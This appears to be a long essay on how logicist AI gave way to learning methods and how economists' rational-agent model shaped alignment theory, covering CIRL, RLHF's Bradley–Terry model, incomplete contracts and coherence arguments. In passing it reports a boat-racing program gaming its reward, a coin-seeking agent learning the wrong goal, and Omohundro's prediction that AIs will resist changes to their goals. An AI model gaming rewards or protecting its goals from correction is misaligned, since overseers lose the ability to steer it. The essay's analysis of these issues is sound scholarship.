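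A program that chains simple rules can infer a burglary from an earthquake. It combines two sensible rules, "an earthquake suggests the alarm will ring" and "a ringing alarm suggests a burglary". A non-monotonic logic can block the conclusion if someone writes in the exception. In a Bayesian network, the exception and the strength of each conclusion follow from the arrows and the probabilities. Reiter's logic has no such strengths, so it leaves a cautious reasoner with no opinion on whether Nixon was a pacifist.

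Exact calculation in a large Bayesian network can take impossibly long, and someone still has to choose the facts and usually the arrows between them. Brooks's objection to the banana puzzle, that the researcher had done the hard part by selecting what mattered, applies here too. But a program can estimate the probabilities by counting cases, so at least part of its knowledge no longer has to come from an expert.

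### Learning what nobody had written down

Neural networks extended this to the choice of facts. A neural network computes its answer from many adjustable numbers, and training changes them gradually to reduce its errors on examples. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In a competition where each program could make five guesses per photograph, theirs missed the right category 15.3 per cent of the time, and the next best entry 26.2 per cent. Nobody had given the network rules for which patterns of light and dark make up a chair. People recognize chairs without being able to state such rules, so no logicist could have written them as premises.

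Language models also learned from text to do a common-sense task that logicists had expected to require axioms. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows at once that "it" is the trophy. Hector Levesque, a prominent logicist, proposed a test made of such sentences in 2011 because he thought passing it would require knowledge about things like trophies and suitcases. The best program in a 2016 competition got 58 per cent right, not far above guessing. By 2019 language models were getting about 90 per cent, though critics replied that the models could solve some of the sentences from associations between words.

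### Cyc

One group of researchers did try to write the axioms. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He wanted to record what readers of an encyclopedia already know, such as that people stay dead once they die and that a glass of water should be carried upright. He hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would contain enough of this knowledge to understand ordinary text and learn the rest by reading.

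His team entered statements into Cyc, checked what it inferred and corrected it, so they were not working from an armchair, as Bobrow and Stefik had accused logicists of doing. In one well-known case, Cyc had been told that people have no electrical parts, and that a man named Fred was shaving with an electric razor. It inferred that the razor was part of Fred while he was shaving, and output a query about whether he was still a person.

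Two of the changes Cyc's builders made support earlier critics. First, they gave up keeping all its knowledge consistent and divided it into "microtheories", so that Dracula could be a vampire in one even though there are no vampires in another. Hewitt had recommended something similar. Second, the builders added more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning routines. In a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Lenat wrote that they had eventually switched off the general theorem prover because it was so rarely the first to make progress. This supports Minsky and McDermott's argument that a system needs advice on how to use each kind of knowledge.

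Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Cyc put the project's total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years of work and 200 million dollars. Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold Cyc for particular uses, such as finding suitable patients for medical studies. Cyc never acquired most of its knowledge by reading. Lenat died in 2023, still arguing that language models needed something like Cyc to be trustworthy.

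Cyc is the best evidence about whether Hayes's plan would have worked with enough people. It doesn't prove that the plan was impossible, since supporters can always say that Cyc needed only a little more knowledge. The company also published few results on tests that outsiders could repeat, so it is hard to know how much common sense the system gained from its 30 million statements.

### The bitter lesson

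Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered a general explanation in his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but that as computers get cheaper, general methods that can use more computation, namely search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. On this reading, Cyc failed because its knowledge grew only as fast as people could type it.

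Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within days that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere. People designed the networks that succeeded at vision to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture, and other people labelled the photographs. The essay also leaves out where data come from. Computation lets a language model absorb an enormous amount of text, but people wrote most of that text, so human knowledge enters through the data. The essay is about performance, which is of limited use to an engineer who needs to know that a program will never fail in some way.

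Sutton's lesson does not count against logic itself, because search is one of his two methods and some of the greatest successes of search on modern computers have been in logic.

### What logic kept

In a satisfiability problem, we must decide whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Suppose the conditions are "a or b", "not a, or c", and "not a, or not c". If a solver guesses that a is true, then c must be true by the second condition and false by the third. The solver therefore records that a must be false, and b follows from the first condition. Since the late 1990s, solvers have recorded a new condition at every dead end, so they don't repeat the same mistake elsewhere in the search. They now handle many industrial problems with millions of variables, although nobody has a method that is fast on every problem.

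Henry Kautz and Bart Selman used such solvers for planning in the 1990s. Their axioms stated which actions could have changed each fact, as in Haas's solution to the frame problem. McDermott also returned to formal notation, and in 1998 he led the design of a standard language for planning problems. A designer using it lists what each action changes, and everything else stays the same.

Engineers also use logic to prove that chips and programs do what their specifications require. Intel took a $475 million charge after customers found in 1994 that its Pentium chip made errors in division, and chip makers then invested heavily in such proofs. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof of about 200,000 lines for the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. Deduction works well here because people wrote the rules that the program follows, so a list of everything that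 can change its state can be complete. The seL4 proof still assumes that the hardware works.

A proof assistant does the same for mathematics. In Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language and a small program checks every step. Writing such proofs used to be extremely slow. In 2014, a team of more than twenty people finished a formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres after over a decade of work.

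Language models have made it much faster to write proofs that a computer can check. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by proposing proofs in the formal language Lean and training on those that Lean accepted. With a companion program for geometry, it scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. In 2025 experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points on the new Olympiad problems, enough for gold, but they wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Lean can't check such proofs, so they had to be graded by people, who can miss errors.

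In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes imagined a program that only checks proofs, while an experimenter supplies them. Now a language model supplies the proofs, which it finds by methods that nobody can fully state, and a checker uses logic to decide whether they are valid. The checker can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for instance, dividing a number by zero gives zero by convention, so a carelessly worded theorem about fractions can be true for a reason unrelated to the original problem.

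### How economists and AI researchers changed course

The change in both fields followed rival methods more closely than it followed criticism. Pure theory's share of the economics journals rose in the decade after Leontief's 1970 address, and fell only as better data and research designs became available. In AI, Dreyfus published his main objections 23 years before Pearl's book and 47 years before the 2012 photograph competition. McCarthy had correctly predicted that only a method that worked much better would replace logic.

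Criticism may still have helped to shape the rivals. In his 1983 article "Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics", the statistician and economist Edward Leamer attacked empirical economists for reporting only the results they liked. Angrist and Pischke answer him in their subtitle. They credit the improvement mainly to research design, which was not the remedy Leamer had emphasized but did solve the problem he had identified.

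Kirman began his 2009 article with Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Hamermesh's samples give this some support. Of the 55 economists who appeared in more than one sampled year and had published at least one theoretical article, 60 per cent published only theory, with or without simulations. Another 31 per cent published theory first and empirical work later, and 9 per cent did the reverse. In 2024, economists who published experiments or articles with newly assembled data were about three years younger on average than the theorists. There is no comparable count for AI, where McDermott's public change of mind is the best-known case.

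The rivals also differed in how directly they competed with what they replaced. Two programs that label photographs can be compared by counting their mistakes on the same images. Card and Krueger's study could challenge a prediction about restaurants, but it could not replace a model of the national economy, so macroeconomists who accepted its result still had a use for equilibrium models.

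## How the economists' rational agent entered AI and alignment theory

In the 1980s, as some AI researchers lost confidence in logic, others began to adopt the economists' rational agent. Alignment researchers later borrowed it from AI.

Von Neumann helped to develop both decision theory and the computer. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), Henrion, Breese and Horvitz recall that some of the earliest programs for medical diagnosis, in the 1960s, used probabilities and expected utility. Many AI researchers then lost interest, partly because they thought the calculations were intractable and the notation too limited to express what experts know. Interest had revived by the time Horvitz, Breese and Henrion surveyed the subject in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988). Bayesian networks had made the probability calculations manageable, and researchers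 could add decisions and utilities to them.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 0.3 probability that Ben has an infection. She assigns these utilities to the possible outcomes:

| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Untreated | 0 | 1 |

Treating him has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.87, and leaving him alone has 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. She should therefore treat him even though he is probably healthy. With a perfect test, she could treat him only if he needed it, which would give 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.94, so the test is worth doing if it lowers expected utility by less than 0.07.

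The doctor can also work out what to ignore. Treatment is better whenever the probability of infection is above one in nine, so she needn't find out whether it is 0.3 or 0.4. Henrion and colleagues recommended that anyone building a model apply the same test, by asking whether a possible addition is likely to change the decision and not just whether it might be relevant. This partly answers Fodor's worry about relevance, but someone still has to think of the addition first.

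Researchers built working programs on these principles, including Pathfinder, an expert system to help pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani 1992).

### From advice to specification

Henrion and colleagues wanted to improve human reasoning rather than copy it. They cited experiments showing that people consistently fail to maximize expected utility, and argued that these failures are the reason to use decision theory, just as our poor mental arithmetic is the reason to use calculators.

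In 1987, Doyle agreed with much of McDermott's attack on logicism. In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992), he wrote that the economic theory of rationality "promises to equal mathematical logic in its importance for the mechanization of reasoning".

The main obstacle was that no finite agent can compute fast enough what perfect rationality requires. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Eric Wefald began *Do the Right Thing* (1991) with this problem. A chess program with two hours for a game would lose on time if it searched for the best possible first move. Russell and Wefald therefore proposed to judge the rationality of a whole program, running on a limited machine over time, instead of each decision.

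Russell and Peter Norvig then organized a textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), around the rational agent, and it became the standard introduction to the field. They defined an ideal rational agent as one that always takes the action expected to score highest on a performance measure, given what the agent has perceived and what it already knows. The designer chooses the performance measure. They distinguished building such agents from building machines that think or act like people.

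*Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) described AI researchers as trying to build a "synthetic homo economicus", modeled on the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics, which the paper called mythical. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), where Parkes taught, introduced an interview with him by saying that people may not always decide rationally but well-conceived algorithms do.

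AI researchers turned the rational agent, which economists had used largely to describe people, into a specification for machines. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) similarly argues that ideas of rationality became normative in AI, as guides for building intelligent machines. AI researchers were not the first to use the theory for more than description, since decision analysts had already treated it as advice.

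Alignment researchers again used the rational agent to describe people. They wanted machines to do what people want, so they needed a way for machines to learn what that is. Most of them assumed that people choose roughly as rational agents do.

### Inferring what a person wants

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, applied the economists' agent to future machines in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He used a coherence argument to predict that self-improving systems would come to act as rational economic agents, and would then try to acquire resources and protect their utility functions from change. In "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield credit him with first observing that an AI system's goal comes from the reward function its designers state, which may differ from what they want. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points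 in a boat-racing game. The program scored highly by circling a group of targets and never finished the race.

Researchers can infer the reward function from behaviour instead of stating it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998 and developed with Andrew Ng in 2000, a program observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximize. Economists had long inferred consumers' preferences from their purchases in much the same way. Inverse reinforcement learning needs extra assumptions, because any given behaviour is optimal under many reward functions. If every outcome earned the same reward, for example, anything a person did would be optimal.

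*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in using this method alone. A robot that watches Anna make coffee every morning may learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want Anna to have it. Anna also teaches the robot less by just making her coffee efficiently than by showing it where she keeps the spare beans and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

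Their solution is a game with two players, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world s and choose actions, a_H and a_R. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ and learns more about it by watching her. Because they share the reward, she gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so the designer needn't reward teaching or learning separately.

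The paper illustrates this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples.

- *If she considers only her own turn,* she makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects this from anyone who prefers staples learns only that θ is below 0.5. If it started with all values equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. They are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9.
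- *If she makes one of each,* the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50.

She therefore gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth as much as 51 of each item, since 92 × (1 − 41/92) = 51.

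Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that earned the most reward. However, the demonstrator was a program, and the 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* points out that a person may find it easier to demonstrate a task well than to teach it optimally, because optimal teaching also requires considering how the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that their best joint plan assumes both players can agree on it beforehand, which they called "clearly infeasible in reality".

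This game specifies how the robot should behave, but it also describes how the human does behave. The human it describes knows exactly what she wants, never changes her mind, and, in the best joint plan, foresees how the robot will interpret her. If these assumptions are false, an economist who makes them about a shopper may forecast badly, but a robot designed around them may misunderstand the person it is trying to help and act on the misunderstanding.

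### The choice model in preference-based training

Developers of language models use a simpler description of people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes two replies to the same request and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a numerical score. They then train the language model to write replies that score highly.

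To turn choices into scores, they need a formula that connects the two. They usually use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that people pick A is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability. Training infers the scores from people's choices, so a reply that people pick 73 per cent of the time ends up scoring about 1 more than its rival.

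The Bradley–Terry formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most common model of human choice in AI alignment. Boltzmann rationality models people as rational agents who make random mistakes. The probability of choosing an option c is proportional to e^(β·EU(c)), where EU(c) is the option's expected utility. When β is zero, people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores in place of expected utilities.

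The model can be tested. If people pick A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, the model implies that they pick A over C about 88 per cent of the time. Groups can easily violate this. Suppose Anna ranks three replies A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Clara ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three replies the same score, just as it would if everyone were indifferent between them.

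When developers pool many people's choices in this way, the reward model stands in for those people much as a representative agent stands in for an economy. A 73 to 27 split could come from one person who wavers or from a large group whose members firmly disagree with each other, and the formula gives the same result in both cases.

### What happened to bounded rationality

Herbert Simon had offered both fields an alternative. In the 1950s he argued that people, who have limited information and computing power, often look for an option that is good enough and then stop, which he called satisficing. He helped write the General Problem Solver and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, largely for his work on how people decide under these limits.

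AI researchers did consider the limits of machines, and in March 1989 they held a symposium at Stanford on AI and limited rationality. In *Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality*, presented there, Doyle (1989) said that researchers sometimes treat limited rationality as a matter of rationing computation, so that an agent with infinite resources would be ideally rational. He thought this left out some important kinds of limitation. Russell and Wefald published a book on the subject two years later, and Russell and Norvig's textbook also covered it.

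Alignment researchers mostly left out Simon's account of *people*. The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes, but only random ones. Suppose Clara reads down a list of forty restaurants and books the third because it is good enough. A program that assumes the rule will count this as evidence that she prefers the third restaurant to the fortieth, though she never read that far. If she chooses this way every week, more data will only make the program more confident that she has this preference.

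Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the Boltzmann rule is useful and discuss ways to improve on it. A designer could add a list of known human biases to the model, but the list would be only as good as current psychology. A program could try to learn a person's biases along with her preferences, but it must assume some limit on the errors people make, since otherwise it can explain any choice as an error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest basing that limit on the assumption that people make good use of limited time and attention. This is close to Simon's idea, though it still treats people as optimizing something.

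### A count of 94 papers

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common these assumptions are. Starting from four influential papers, they found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. The last column below gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

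| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between readers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses utility maximization | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Lets preferences stand for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |

The agreement of 84 per cent is only a little better than chance, since two readers who each answered "yes" at random for 87 per cent of the papers would agree on 77 per cent of them. Smart and colleagues put the overall average agreement at around 85 per cent, but the fifteen questions in their table average about 70 per cent.

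The first figure also depends on a broad rule, under which a paper counted if it used utility maximization "implicitly or explicitly" as part of its technical framework. A paper that trained a reward model could therefore count without mentioning utility. All four starting papers are about training models on human preferences, and work that cites them is likely to use similar methods, which is why Smart and colleagues call the result unsurprising. The sample also provides little evidence about agent foundations, because researchers in that field have less reason to cite papers on training language models.

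The finding that most papers don't define values is more informative, because the sampling doesn't guarantee it, but it has the lowest agreement of the three. It fits the finding that 91 per cent of the papers did not specify whose values the model should follow.

An engineer can use a score as a training signal without believing that people have a utility function in their heads. Smart and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that researchers who use this framework are committed to believing that values are individual, static and reducible to a single scale. In one of the four starting papers, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) state that their method aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

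### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the approach that Smart and colleagues counted "preferentist", and divide it into four claims. The first is that people approximately maximize a utility function. The second is that rational agents, including AI systems, should maximize expected utility. The third is that a system aligned with one person should satisfy her preferences as fully as possible, and the fourth is that a system aligned with many people should do the same for their combined preferences. A researcher can hold some of these claims without the others, but most approaches to alignment assume at least two.

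One of their objections is that some values have no common scale. Suppose Clara can't decide between a job near her parents and a job with better prospects far away. If the two had equal utility for her, an extra 100 dollars a year for either would settle the matter. Suppose she still can't decide with the raise. Then no single utility function represents her preferences. They violate the completeness axiom, though Clara doesn't seem irrational.

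Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences can change with the context. Ben may prefer a reply that flatters him and still judge another reply more accurate. If a developer asks him only which reply he prefers, his answer will mix his taste for flattery with his judgement of accuracy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want the people affected by a system to negotiate standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and developers to align the system with those standards.

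This proposal changes what developers ask people more than it changes the mathematics. Labellers could compare two replies by how well each meets an agreed standard, and developers could still use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn these comparisons into scores. The scores would measure how well a reply meets the standard instead of how much people like it. The formula would still fail if labellers applied the standard in conflicting ways, and someone would have to decide on the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their alternatives as a research agenda, not a finished method.

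### Incomplete contracts

Smart and colleagues trace the field's narrow view of values to economics, while Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use another part of economics to correct that view. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was lead author on the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the employer will pay for every action in every circumstance, much as the Arrow–Debreu model requires a market for every good in every contingency. Economists and legal scholars have known for decades that people can't write such contracts. The parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what happened. Designers of reward functions face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call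 misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

If so, designers should plan for errors in the reward function, and economists have studied how. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will spend less time on creative problem-solving, which the tests don't measure, so a fixed salary may work better. By the same reasoning, a designer who can't reliably reward a self-driving car for cooperating with other drivers may need to weaken its reward for speed, even though speed is easy to measure.

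Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take their main lesson from law. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. She walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded in the same way knocks it over. The worker understands that her contract has implied terms, which come from law and custom, and that ignoring them could mean paying for the vase, losing her job or feeling ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on such outside norms.

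In "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment," Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield discuss a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in its path. A human worker would know to walk around the vase, even if the employment contract didn't mention it. They consider writing all such norms into the robot as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, for example, nobody may care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. The robot would have to work out what the people around it would accept, as the worker does.

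In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that economists' agents are people with desires of their own, whereas a robot is misaligned only because it lacks information about what the human wants. The 2018 paper revises this claim, arguing that a robot whose designers gave it the wrong reward function has something like interests of its own, so economists' models of conflict between employer and employee do apply.

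The comparison is more convincing as an account of the problem than as a solution. Implied terms work partly because people care about their wages and reputations and feel shame. A robot that could predict exactly who would object to a broken vase would still need a reason not to break it, and its designers would have to supply that reason through training.

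## Does calling an AI a utility maximizer predict anything?

By 1974 economists knew that rational consumers can produce almost any excess demand, so assuming that consumers are rational rules out little about it. Many alignment researchers have expected advanced AI systems to behave as if they maximized expected utility, and we can similarly ask what a single system could do that would prove them wrong.

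### A utility function for every behaviour

Calling an AI a utility maximizer predicts nothing about its behaviour if utility may depend on everything that happens. Suppose a robot arm can twitch left or right once a second, and in three seconds it twitches left, right, left. If we assign a utility of 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven possible sequences, the arm maximized utility. Had it twitched right three times, we could have assigned the 1 to that sequence instead. The function doesn't help us predict the fourth twitch either, because we can extend it to favour left or right.

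Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that every policy maximizes some utility function. A policy is a rule stating which action an agent takes after each possible history. For any policy, let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy then scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score. This works for a robot that constantly twitches, and for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A.

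Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not exclude such agents. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, and in a world without chance they require little more than transitivity. We can always satisfy transitivity by ranking the history an agent produced above all others. The axioms rule out more if the outcomes are states of the world at one moment, because the same state can come up in many choices. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences concern only such states. People also have preferences about the past. Someone who wants to keep a promise, to use an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, cares about what she said last week as well as the state of the world today.

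### What behaviour reveals about goals

Researchers who try to infer a reward function from behaviour meet the same problem. In 2000 Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal. Suppose a robot can go to the kitchen or the hall at each step, and always goes to the kitchen. Its behaviour is optimal whenever the kitchen's reward is at least as high as the hall's. Rewards of 10 and 0 fit, but so do 10 and 9, or 0 and 0. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that make the observed behaviour beat its alternatives by a wide margin. This preference excludes constant rewards, but the robot's behaviour doesn't justify it.

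Ng and Russell assumed the behaviour was optimal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A perfect planner finds the policy that earns the most reward, and other planners make mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

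Suppose Anna can have cake or fruit every evening, and always takes the cake. Three explanations are:

| Value of cake to Anna | Value of fruit to Anna | How she chooses | What a helpful robot should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes what she values more | Cake |
| 0 | 1 | Takes what she values less | Fruit |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cake out of habit | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

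The second explanation is strange, but it is hardly more complicated than the first, so its complexity gives us little reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that explains Anna's behaviour is enough to compute it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour. Explanations like those in the table come close to this minimum. A true account of a person's desires and weaknesses would probably be longer, so favouring simplicity could even count against it.

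If Anna says she regrets the cake, her statement is more behaviour to explain. We can use it as evidence of her preferences only if we assume that people who express regret are usually reporting a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and conclude that observation alone can't supply it.

All three explanations predict that Anna will take the cake tomorrow, so someone who only wants to predict what she will have for dinner doesn't need to choose between them, but someone designing a robot to help her does. The twitching arm is a different problem, because in that case the utility function doesn't even predict the behavior.

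### The coherence argument

Researchers who expected AI systems to maximize expected utility had a coherence argument for it, which runs as follows.

1. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not accept such losses.
3. Its preferences therefore satisfy the axioms.
4. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it acts as if it maximized expected utility.
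5. Such an agent will pursue goals, and will therefore seek resources and protect its goals from change.

Philosophers support the first step with examples called money pumps. Suppose a trading program prefers a ticket to Athens to one to Berlin, Berlin to Cairo, and Cairo to Athens. It will pay 1 dollar to exchange any ticket for one it prefers. It starts with the Cairo ticket and 100 dollars. It trades with a dealer, exchanging Cairo for Berlin, then Berlin for Athens, then Athens for Cairo, which leaves it with the Cairo ticket and 97 dollars. After 33 such rounds, it has the same ticket and 1 dollar.

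Another money pump works against programs that violate independence. Suppose a program prefers Athens to Berlin, but prefers a coin toss between Berlin and Cairo to a coin toss between Athens and Cairo. It holds a voucher for Athens on heads and Cairo on tails, and pays 1 dollar before the toss to change the Athens prize to Berlin. If the coin lands heads, it pays another dollar to change Berlin back to Athens. It ends up with the prize the original voucher would have given it, but is 2 dollars poorer on heads and 1 dollar poorer on tails.

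Inconsistent beliefs can also cost a program money. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, it will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns 1 dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns 1 dollar if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so it loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

### Whether avoiding losses requires a utility function

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem establishes the claim this argument relies on. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved which preferences a utility function can represent, but their theorem isn't about losses. Money-pump arguments do show how an agent can incur losses, but they rely on assumptions about how the agent behaves over a series of choices.

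According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book has the most extensive set of money-pump arguments. Gustafsson argues for completeness first and then uses it to argue for the other three axioms, so Thornley's challenge to the completeness argument also threatens the other three.

Clara, for instance, could not decide between a job near her parents and one far away, even when one paid 100 dollars more. Suppose she is offered the nearby job with the extra 100 dollars. She might exchange it for the distant job, since she prefers neither, and then exchange that for the nearby job without the extra money, losing 100 dollars for nothing. She can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up. If she can foresee the offers, this rule never forces her to choose something she likes less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Petersen formalized such a rule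 and showed that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Clara can therefore avoid exploitation even though no utility function represents her preferences.

This dispute is partly about the word "theorem", since nobody denies that the program with circular preferences loses its money. The important question is whether capable agents will have complete preferences, and Thornley's rule shows that they can avoid exploitation without them. Agents with incomplete preferences would also be harder to predict. Whether Clara accepts the nearby job, for example, depends on what she has already turned down.

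The second step is also doubtful. An agent may never meet a dealer who can exploit its inconsistencies, and removing them can use more resources than it saves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, agents can't feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. Such agents have to settle for approximations, and a capable agent with limited computing power might reasonably do so.

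Shah disputes the last step. Nobody can pump money out of a twitching robot, because it won't trade anything. Even the ticket program satisfies the axioms if its preferences can cover whole histories. It may prefer to exchange tickets in a circle and pay 3 dollars to do so, in which case it is no worse off by its own standards. A money pump therefore reveals a mistake only if we already assume that the program has preferences about which ticket and how much money it ends up with.

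Shah points out that Omohundro made such an assumption openly in his paper on AI drives, where he defined an AI as a system with goals and derived utility maximization from that. Shah denies only that intelligence by itself implies having goals. In his view, the claim that people are likely to build AI systems with goals is separate and needs evidence about people. Richard Ngo examined the disagreement in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and found Shah broadly correct, but thought the issue was more complex. Ngo later lost confidence in the definitions he had used, but not in the general conclusion.

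### Whether training supplies the goals

Defenders of the coherence argument reply that developers don't train systems to have arbitrary preferences over histories. Suppose a program in a maze earns 1 point for reaching the exit and loses 0.01 for each step. A direct route of 10 steps scores 0.90, and the same route with a four-step loop scores 0.86. Training makes the direct route more likely, so a program that often looped at first would tend to stop. Developers now train language models on long tasks and grade the result, for example by running tests on the finished code. This favours systems that do whatever produces the result.

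This is a good reason to expect AI systems with goals, but it is a different argument, which relies mostly on the premise about training. It doesn't identify the goal, because training rewards any behaviour that scores well, and several goals may produce that behaviour. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported an experiment with a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. After training an agent to reach the coin, they moved the coin elsewhere. The agent often ignored it and ran to the end. "It seeks the coin" and "it seeks the end of the level" had fitted the agent's behaviour in training equally well, and the new levels distinguished them. If we allow any utility function over histories, no such experiment could count against the claim that the agent maximizes utility, because some function fits whatever the agent does.

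Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim. Shah's construction starts from behaviour and invents preferences to match, whereas Grace considers an agent that already has internal preferences. Coherence then limits which behaviour can go with those preferences, so pressure to become more coherent should change what the agent does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts both that any behaviour is consistent with coherence and that agents may face some pressure to become more coherent. To test this, researchers would have to identify an agent's preferences without relying on the behaviour they want to predict. That is easy if a programmer wrote the utility function, but much harder if the agent is a neural network.

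*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and pursuing goals. One possible connection is that goal-directed behaviour has a short description. "It tries to win" helps us forecast thousands of moves by a good chess program, whereas the utility function we invented for the twitching arm is as long as the list of twitches. Calling a system a utility maximizer is therefore informative to the extent that its utility function is shorter than the record of behaviour it explains.

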